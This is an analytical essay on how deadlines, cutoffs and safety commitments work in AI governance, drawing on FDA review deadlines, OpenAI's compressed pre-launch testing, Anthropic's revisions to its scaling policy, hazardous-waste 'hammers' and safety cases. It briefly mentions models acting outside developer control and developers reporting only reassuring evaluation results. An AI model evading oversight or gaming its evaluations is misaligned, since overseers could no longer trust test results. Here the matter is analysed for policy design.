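| EU high-risk duties from August 2026 | EU legislators | Legal power over companies | Possible fines | Legislators moved the date before it arrived |

The EU case shows the limit of legal authority as a solution, because legislators who can bind companies to a deadline can also release them before it arrives. But to change the dates, legislators had to propose a new law, debate it in public and pass it, whereas the other deadlines passed without anyone having to act. Every company remains bound by the new dates unless legislators pass another law.

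### Drug approvals just before a deadline

When people do have to act by a certain date, their decisions can be worse. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. After patients complained that they were waiting too long for useful drugs, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The act let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency committed to deadlines for finishing its reviews.

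A drug does not get approved under this system just because a deadline passes. The FDA can reject it or ask the company for more evidence. But reviewers who are running out of time may stop looking for problems too early.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked at when the FDA approved drugs and what happened to them afterwards. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. The deadlines clearly affected the agency's timing, because approvals piled up in the last weeks before them. The drugs approved in those weeks also had more trouble later:

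| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal are 5.5 times as high, which is not quite the same as a drug being 5.5 times as likely to be withdrawn. If 2% of drugs approved at other times are later withdrawn, their odds of withdrawal are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 5.5 gives odds of about 0.112, which is a probability of 0.112 ÷ 1.112, or about 10%. Across the confidence interval, the probability could range from 2.6% to 36%. Because withdrawals are rare, the study is better evidence that the risk was higher than of how much higher it was.

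The FDA disputed the result. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, who worked for the agency, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the link with safety problems was no longer statistically significant in their own analysis. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors but maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts discuss a drug, and suggested that deadlines may interfere with deliberation late in a review and with how the agency communicates risks. The repeated finding makes a data error a less likely explanation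 for the whole pattern, though Carpenter was the lead researcher on both studies.

The FDA did not assign deadlines to drugs at random in either study. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and spend longer on drugs with doubtful evidence, so the drugs left near the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushes. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a useful comparison because their reviews also took a long time, but the reviewers had already missed the date. If those drugs have fewer problems than the ones approved just before the deadline, difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

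Even if the deadlines caused some unsafe approvals, they may have been worth having. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life because the user-fee system brought drugs to market sooner. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years. The lowest gain minus the highest loss is still a benefit of 84,000 years. But the FDA might have kept most of that benefit and avoided some of the harm by giving reviewers a little longer on difficult cases.

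### Short tests before OpenAI's launches

An AI company usually sets its own launch date and tests its own model, while the FDA's reviewers at least work for an agency that doesn't sell the drugs they review.

In July 2024, the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* reported that some OpenAI safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. According to its sources, the company compressed the tests into about a week and planned a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The tests were an early trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

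OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said they had completed the tests on a tight schedule and that the company was rethinking how it ran them. OpenAI's account supports the claim that the launch date shortened the time for testing, but the company denied that this made the testing inadequate.

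Families allege in pending lawsuits that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests so it could launch the model before a competing Google announcement. The tests that the Washington Post described covered catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, so another month of them would probably not have revealed slower harms such as dependence on the chatbot.

The following April, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test some of OpenAI's new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, said it had done so in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and expected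 that more effort would get better performance from the model.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported criticism that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones.

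The strength of this answer depends on how much automation speeds up the search. Suppose testers find half of a model's remaining serious flaws every four weeks. They would find about 99% in 26 weeks, but only 16% in one week. If automation let them work four times as fast, they would find 50% in a week. To match the 26-week result, they would have to work 26 times as fast. Automated tests may be that much faster at repeating known attacks, but they help much less with dangers no one has thought to test for, like the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4.

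The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Outside testers had only days with Claude Opus 4.6, and according to Anthropic's system card, its staff were under time pressure when they used the model to fix the software that tested it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the model's "Critical" designation, but it had already been studying the danger for weeks. Anthropic postponed a training run, which shows that a company can give up its own date when it wants to.

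These cases don't show whether short tests lead to more harm. To find out, researchers would need a list of many releases, with the time available to review each one and the problems that appeared later, like the data Carpenter and his colleagues had for drugs. Companies could make this possible by publishing how many days each group of testers had with the final version of a model.

### What a date can do

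The drug reviews and the weapons talks suggest that a deadline can get work finished if a particular group has to deliver something by that date. FDA reviewers made their decisions, and the government experts adopted a report. Guterres's treaty date gave no one such a task. It may have kept attention on the issue, and its supporters could cite it when they asked for negotiations, but any government could let it pass without refusing anything.

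A decision made by a deadline is not necessarily a good one. For example, the White House gave the companies in its accord 28 days to hire external auditors. The deadline may well get auditors hired, but it can't ensure that they are competent or independent. A company in a hurry may choose a firm it already knows over one that would ask harder questions.

A deadline does less damage when the person facing it can meet it by saying no, as the FDA can by rejecting a drug. A launch date for an AI model makes refusal harder because the company may already have booked the event and told customers, so a tester who wants another week has to ask everyone to change their plans. If the company instead set a date for deciding whether to launch, both options would stay open for longer.

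Companies could also fix the length of the tests instead of the day they end. Suppose outside testers are due to have four weeks with a finished model before its launch, but training runs two weeks late. If the launch date stays the same, the testers lose half their time. If the company has promised them four weeks with the final version, the launch moves back two weeks instead. The rule doesn't guarantee careful testing, and a competitor without such a rule may launch first. But outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise by comparing the date the testers received the final version with the launch date.

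## Why those bound by a cutoff move it

A company that promises outside testers four weeks with every finished model may regret the promise when a competitor is about to launch. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used flood plains as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built the houses, the government would rather pay than let them flood. People can foresee this, so they build.

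A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a company gains trust, recruits and influence worth 10 by making the promise, and there is a 30% chance that it will later build a dangerous model and have to pause, losing 20. In advance, the promise is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so the company should make it. By the time the dangerous model exists, the company has already had the 10. It would lose 20 by pausing, but only some of its reputation by breaking the promise. If that reputation is worth less than 20, the company does better to break the promise, and anyone who can foresee this has little reason to trust it.

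A company that writes its own safety policy can usually release itself from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or get outside permission. The main constraint on changing its promises is therefore what employees, customers and politicians would think.

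Laws that fine a developer for violating its own framework could make breaking a promise more expensive. But Anthropic complies with those laws through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Eight revisions in under three years

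The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, took the if-then form, with a pause in development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. The company has revised it eight times since:

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help now prompts more tests instead of stronger safeguards. A new threshold covers AI research | Mixed |
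| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied promise to pause goes. Public safety goals and regular risk reports come in | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
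| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled AI progress, and a note that Anthropic is free to pause anyway | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Probably looser |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research. Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report, but may show the full text to fewer staff | Mixed |

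The promise to pause always had an exception for competitors. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI trace how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the US government to act. The second exception is much easier to meet, because a competitor only has to be less careful than Anthropic.

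Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only in certain circumstances. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections whatever others do. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

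Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

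Neither promise covers a close race in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a delay would hurt the company most. Anthropic may still choose to delay in that case, as it did in November 2026 with its next training run.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers showed restraint, but each developer loses by doing so alone. The company argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

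Whether it would happen depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose Anthropic adds a 1% risk of catastrophe and two competitors add 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If Anthropic stops, the total falls to 6%, unless losing its research and example makes the others more dangerous. The total would exceed 7% only if each competitor's risk rose from 3% to more than 3.5%, an increase of more than a sixth. Nobody has measured this effect. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies copied its filters for biological weapons. That is evidence of influence, but the policy they copied in those first months included the promise to pause.

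The second reason is that Anthropic could not by itself have met the requirements at higher levels. It quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security that can stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

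Version 3.0 also addressed an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. If a declaration leads to a pause, the people who make it have a strong reason to find that the model is still below the threshold. Suppose that failing to declare a real crossing would eventually cost a company 50 in lawsuits and lost trust. If declaring it costs 20, the company gains from declaring only if it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 40% (20 ÷ 50). If declaring it leads only to a report and costs 1, that figure falls to 2%. A harsher consequence therefore raises the threshold in practice, even if nobody changes the wording.

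The AI research threshold shows how much room there can be for judgement. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration of AI progress below the required factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is so close to 2 that small choices about the data could change the answer. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold already looked crossed, although most of the researchers concerned had leaned the other way about the July models.

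On 10 November, nine months after it dropped the implied pause, Anthropic declared that threshold met. The milder consequence may have made the company more willing to do so, but there are other explanations. METR had published its findings five days earlier. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it made the declaration in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements.

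A mild consequence has an obvious disadvantage, however. The company may be more honest about the danger while doing less about it.

### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also helped develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. He says he never thought a promise to pause unilaterally was wise, and wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of making one. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices they could adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

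In his view, a target pushes a company forward only if it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic built much better defences against people who trick its models into helping with weapons because the policy required them and they turned out to be feasible. But staff could not see how to meet the higher security requirements without stopping work for years, so those requirements distorted both their plans and their assessments of risk.

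Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, but he doubts that anyone can write down in advance when one would be a good idea. He expects that a pause now would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more believable from a company in the lead than from one that has fallen behind. Calvin's list of complaints includes a similar remark from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". However, this argument can justify staying in the race at any level of danger.

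Critics answered that many people had relied on the promise. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as tying the company to the mast. Others said people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had always written about exceptions for competitors. But the critics were largely complaining about what other employees had told them. The critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the rule that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. They argued that a condition was never a commitment if leaders can remove it whenever they no longer agree with it.

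Williams and Freund at GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic let people wrongly believe that the pause was binding, and that the change makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release won't cause the same reaction. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

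They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They value the new risk reports, particularly because these also cover models used only internally. They still object that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, the company should push harder for it.

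Anthropic has since done some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He gives no test for when this new promise would apply.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. The wait Anthropic is adopting alone is about a fifth as long as the one it thinks is needed, which is consistent with its argument about collective action. Outsiders could check this promise if Anthropic published the dates.

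### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on competitors. The table compares the versions each company published in 2025 with Anthropic's clauses:

| Policy | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by another developer | It may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards and must press the US government to act |
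| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor develops or releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | It may not adopt all of its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead, or competitors are demonstrably safe | It must delay until its own protections are good enough |

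OpenAI set itself the most specific limits. It has to confirm rigorously that the competitor's system exists, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's wording is broader. The company describes its protections as recommendations for the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. It doesn't say how many others or who decides.

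OpenAI's limits slow a race to the bottom but may not stop it. If every careful company is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, a single reckless developer can lower the standard for all. The requirement not to raise overall risk should prevent this, but it relies on estimating how much risk each company adds, and that amount can look small for every company in turn.

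Anthropic's current policy instead requires both the company's board and its trustees to approve the risk report if the company justifies a decision mainly by the risks that competitors already pose. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. The report must also describe what the company knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but Anthropic's own institutions still make the decision.

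### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Companies might keep their promises more easily if everyone knew exactly where the danger began. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar idea about climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Participants played in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them, and each contributed chip paid everyone in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and pledge an amount, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

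An equal share of the 150 chips was 15 per player. A player who gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones paid €1 + €5 = €6. The player got back 150 × €0.05 = €7.50 from the group's contributions, and nobody lost the €15.

When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. They did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Players in those groups tended to propose more than they pledged, and to pledge more than they gave.

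This happens because one more chip can be worth far more to its contributor when the threshold is known. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group has contributed 149. The last chip costs its owner at most €1 and saves them €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly changes this, because even a €10 loss is far more than €1. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. The contributor gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the normal payment, a total of €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. All ten players together gain €2, so the group is better off if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the €1 chips.

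A narrower range can restore cooperation, but only if it is narrow enough:

| Where the threshold could be | What one more chip is worth to its owner |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 |
| 125 to 175 | €0.35 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 |

An expensive chip is worth contributing only when the range is less than about 16 chips wide. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour changed markedly around such a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it makes the range very narrow. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 raises the value of a chip by only €0.15.

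This fits Anthropic's experience that its "zone of ambiguity" made a weak case for industry-wide action. A company that gives up a few months of progress bears the whole loss itself, and it can't point to a particular catastrophe that the delay prevented.

The comparison with AI developers is far from exact. The players had equal stakes and played for small sums, whereas the winner of an AI race may expect enormous profits, and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't in the race. Contributions in the game simply add up, but one developer might cause an AI catastrophe however careful the others are, which makes restraint by the rest less valuable. On the other hand, developers have some help that the players lacked. There are only a few leading developers, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can punish those who break a rule.

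Governments, or companies by agreement, can also set a visible line, such as an amount of training compute, even if nobody knows where the real danger begins. This doesn't fully recreate the game with a known threshold, because a group that fell short in that game suffered the disaster, while a company that crosses a chosen line may suffer nothing unless somebody enforces it.

### When a cutoff deserves to move

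Some of Anthropic's changes corrected mistakes. In 2023 it treated an AI system's ability to copy itself and adapt as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, partly because it wanted some threshold while it learned more. A year later it concluded that such abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify those safeguards. The first policy required a fixed safety margin between the tested model and the danger line, but the company found that its tests weren't good enough to measure one. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, whose literal wording had covered many existing models.

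Keeping a bad cutoff has its own dangers, since staff may spend their time on the wrong risk or stop taking the policy seriously. People who set a limit before the technology exists will often get it wrong, as Collingridge's work on early control suggests. But a company that wants to avoid an inconvenient duty can use the same argument.

The direction of a company's revisions over time is one clue to whether it is evading its cutoffs. Suppose an honest company finds its cutoffs too strict as often as too lenient, so half its revisions loosen them, while an evasive company loosens them 95% of the time. An observer who starts at 50% should put the chance of evasion at 66% after one loosening and 87% after three in a row. If the first revision were a tightening, the estimate would fall to 9%. But if the company deliberately started with strict cutoffs because it knew little, most honest revisions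 would loosen them too. If 80% of honest revisions did so, three loosenings in a row would raise the estimate only to 63%.

Anthropic's record is mixed by this measure, but dropping the promise to pause matters more than several small improvements in reporting. It is more useful to judge each change separately by asking whether the company had learned something about the danger, whether it acted before it knew what result the old rule would give, and what now protects against the same harm.

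The change to the threshold for copying and adaptation does fairly well, because Anthropic based it on a new view of the danger. The removal of the pause does not, because Anthropic said that safeguards were too hard to achieve alone and that competitors might not follow, without claiming that the models were safer than it had thought. Those may be good reasons, and Anthropic gave them openly, but they concern the burden of keeping the promise rather than where the danger begins.

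The timing is ambiguous. Anthropic made the change before any model had reached the higher levels, so it didn't break the promise when it came due. But a promise is also easier to withdraw early, when no model is waiting and the public has nothing specific to object to. Version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. Declaring that threshold crossed would have required little more than the reports the company was already writing voluntarily, so it had little to gain by avoiding the declaration, but an outsider can't easily tell this change from an evasion.

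A company could make the distinction easier to draw by continuing to report, for a year or so, whether its new models would have crossed the old threshold. For Anthropic, that would have meant reporting whether each model after Claude Opus 4.6 met the entry-level researcher test. If the models stayed well below the old threshold, the change would look harmless. If they crossed it soon afterwards, people could ask what the old policy would have required and whether the company had done it.

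## What happens by default, and who declares the line crossed

Even if nobody moves a cutoff, the people responsible for it may reach the date without a decision or with conflicting evidence. Whoever wrote the rule has usually determined, sometimes unintentionally, whether the activity then stops or continues.

### Silence that approves and silence that refuses

Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model, and the regulator has 60 days to answer. Under approval by silence, the developer may release the model on day 61 if the regulator hasn't answered. Clinical trials in the United States work this way. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Under refusal by silence, the developer has to wait for a yes, however long that takes, as a drug company does before it can sell the finished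 drug.

A sunset clause puts an end date on a permission or restriction that is already in force. When a licence expires, the activity stops until somebody renews it, but when a six-month pause expires, the activity starts again. Ord preferred a moratorium for this reason.

The default also affects who has a reason to hurry. Under the US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), existing hazardous waste sites could keep operating under interim rules until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided on their permits. Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, explains that the interim rules were looser than the permit rules, so the sites had little incentive to seek a permit. In 1984 Congress reversed the default for sites that disposed of waste on land. They would lose their interim status after a year unless they had filed a full application.

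When silence counts as refusal, the opposite problem arises. A regulator who fears blame for a bad approval can put off answering, and people go without a product that may be safe.

When the evidence is unclear, the better default depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly allowing a system is 4 times as bad as wrongly stopping it, stopping is the better default when the chance of harm is above 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, stopping is better whenever the chance is above 1%. People can therefore agree on what the test results show and still want opposite defaults.

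### The 1984 hazardous waste law

Congress had tried ordinary deadlines first. The 1976 act gave the EPA 18 months to write its hazardous waste rules. The agency missed the date, citizens sued, and it issued the rules in three parts between February 1980 and July 1982, under a court order.

In the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, the U.S. Congress included what lawyers call hammers, which are strict requirements that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. The most important ones concerned disposal on land, such as in landfills and waste ponds. Anyone who wanted to put untreated hazardous waste there had to show "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous would leak out for as long as the waste stayed hazardous. Otherwise they had to treat the waste first, to a standard set by the EPA. If the EPA had not set a standard by the deadline, even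 well-treated waste would be banned from land disposal.

| Deadline | Months after the law passed | Wastes | If the EPA did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | 24 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Full ban |
| July 1987 | 32 | The "California list", such as liquids with a lot of cyanide or lead | Full ban |
| August 1988 | 45 | First third of the other listed wastes | Weaker ban |
| June 1989 | 55 | Second third | Weaker ban |
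| May 1990 | 66 | Every listed waste still without a rule | Full ban |

Under the weaker ban, a company could still use a landfill or waste pond if the site met the technical requirements for new ones, which included at least two liners and groundwater monitoring. The company also had to certify that it had looked for somewhere to treat the waste and had found no practical alternative. The weaker ban lasted until the EPA issued its rule or the full ban took effect in May 1990.

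Congress let the EPA postpone a ban by up to two years if the country did not have enough treatment capacity. The agency could also give a company that had already signed a contract for new capacity another year, renewable once, for a total delay of at most four years. But the agency had to act to grant any of these delays, so a ban still took effect if it did nothing.

A hammer changes what companies want from their regulator. Suppose a treatment standard costs a company $10 million a year and a full ban costs it $50 million. Without a hammer, the company saves $10 million for each year the agency is late. If a hammer imposes the ban at the deadline, each year of delay costs the company $40 million more than the standard would, so it has good reason to help the agency finish.

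### What the agency did

In August 1988, at one of the deadlines backed by a weaker ban, the EPA still had no treatment standards for part of the first third of the wastes, so the weaker ban took effect for them. Hill, who worked as a lawyer at the EPA, calls the hammers effective but overstates the agency's record in writing that it issued all its treatment standards on time.

Hammers also seem to have worked better than ordinary deadlines. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that ordinary deadlines speed up federal agencies' work only modestly. The 1984 law set 76 deadlines, eight of them with hammers, according to *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By April 1988 the EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due and 24 of about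 61 ordinary ones, or 39%.

Four deadlines are too few to prove much. If the agency had a 39% chance of meeting each deadline, it would meet at least three of the four about 17% of the time.

The wastes that EPA added to its list after 1984 provide a better comparison. The agency had to set the same kind of treatment standard for each of them within six months, but Congress attached no hammer. EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it missed these deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the agency agreed to a new schedule. It issued the resulting rules, along with changes forced by another lawsuit, between 1991 and 1998. EPA had been given two to five and a half years for the older wastes, so the missing hammer may not be the whole explanation for the delays. Still, the work was similar, and the agency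 met most of its deadlines only when missing them would trigger a ban.

### How hammers distort priorities

The EPA put statutory deadlines first, which left less time for work without them. GAO reported that about 2,500 of the country's 5,000 hazardous waste facilities might need to clean up existing contamination, and that this could take until 2025 even if it began at once. The EPA had not set goals for the clean-up or fully started the programme, and the contamination could be getting worse in the meantime. GAO thought Congress should consider having the agency set measurable goals and a long-term strategy instead.

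Porter (1986), who ran the EPA's waste programme, said hammers were typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. He expected the whole reformed programme to cost companies $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion for the old one. A later Hoover Institution article objected that the land disposal restrictions applied regardless of costs and benefits, and that hazardous waste policy failed to direct money towards the worst contamination.

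The standards that the EPA hurried to finish may also have been worse. A court later found that those issued for the last deadline did not go far enough for some wastes, and the EPA had to reconsider them. One lost case doesn't prove that haste was the cause, but drug reviewers also seem to have made more mistakes just before a deadline. A deadline backed by a ban puts an agency under more pressure than an ordinary one.

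These objections are reasons not to use hammers for everything. Congress chose which tasks got a hammer, so whether the agency's priorities were distorted depends on whether Congress chose well. Congress tried to deal with the more dangerous wastes first, but it attached no similar penalty to leaving old contamination in the ground.

### A hammer for AI

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI. For example, if a regulator missed its deadline for publishing testing standards, no developer could release a model above a certain size until the standards were published. Developers would then want the standards finished. When standards were late in the EU, legislators postponed the duties instead.

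They could do the same to a hammer, so its effect depends on whether people believe it will be enforced. Suppose a full ban on new releases would cost developers 50, but they think there is only a 10% chance that legislators would let it happen. Their expected cost is 5. If a weaker rule would cost them 15 and they think it has an 80% chance of taking effect, their expected cost is 12, which gives them more than twice as much reason to help.

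The weaker ban of 1988 is therefore a useful precedent. If a regulator has not decided on an AI model after 60 days, the developer could be allowed to offer it only to a limited group of vetted customers, under stronger safeguards. Some people would benefit from the model before the decision, and the developer and the regulator would both still have a reason to settle the matter. This would not work for a model that one customer could use to cause a catastrophe, or one that is dangerous inside the developer's laboratory.

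### Safety cases and the burden of proof

If a rule stops a system unless it is safe, the developer needs a way to show that it is. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Kingdom made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

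A developer might claim that it can release a model to the public without giving much help to criminals who attack company networks. The case for this could rest on four further claims:

1. The safeguards block almost all requests for help with an attack.
2. Anyone who gets past them loses their account before they can finish.
3. Nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.
4. The tests behind the first two claims resemble what real criminals do.

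The developer then has to provide evidence for each claim, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. Setting out the claims also shows how quickly doubts add up. If all four have to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer can be only about 81% confident in the whole case (0.95⁴), assuming the claims are independent.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so unclear evidence counts against release. If a test leaves a 39% chance that a model is above a danger threshold, the developer has to wait to release it until it can explain why the model is safe anyway. It could do this by showing that its safeguards would work even if the model were above the threshold.

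In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs can continue, so a developer would have to stop and justify itself long before release. The earlier check matters because a model can be stolen, or can act outside its developer's control, before any customer uses it. But the safety case is harder to make at that stage, since the developer has to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do. The proposal also raises the question of who would decide whether the case is good enough, because a developer that judges its own case doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company.

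The usual objection to safety cases is that the developer writes them. It knows the most about its system, but it also wants to release it, and it chooses the evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the most reassuring, the chance that it has a good result to show is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A rule that developers must list every test they ran, including those they abandoned, would expose this particular trick.

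Honest authors can also write bad safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. They had set out to document its safety rather than test it. An AI developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the eleventh.

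### Who gets to decide

Somebody has to accept or reject the safety case, or declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Whoever decides needs to see the evidence and be free to give an unwelcome answer. Somebody, not necessarily the same person, must also be able to stop the release.

| Who decides | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
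| The developer | Complete | None | Complete, for its own models | Normal practice |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially deep, on terms agreed with the developer | Outsiders, but present at the developer's invitation | None, unless the developer grants it | Anthropic has committed to them, and OpenAI has promised to match it |
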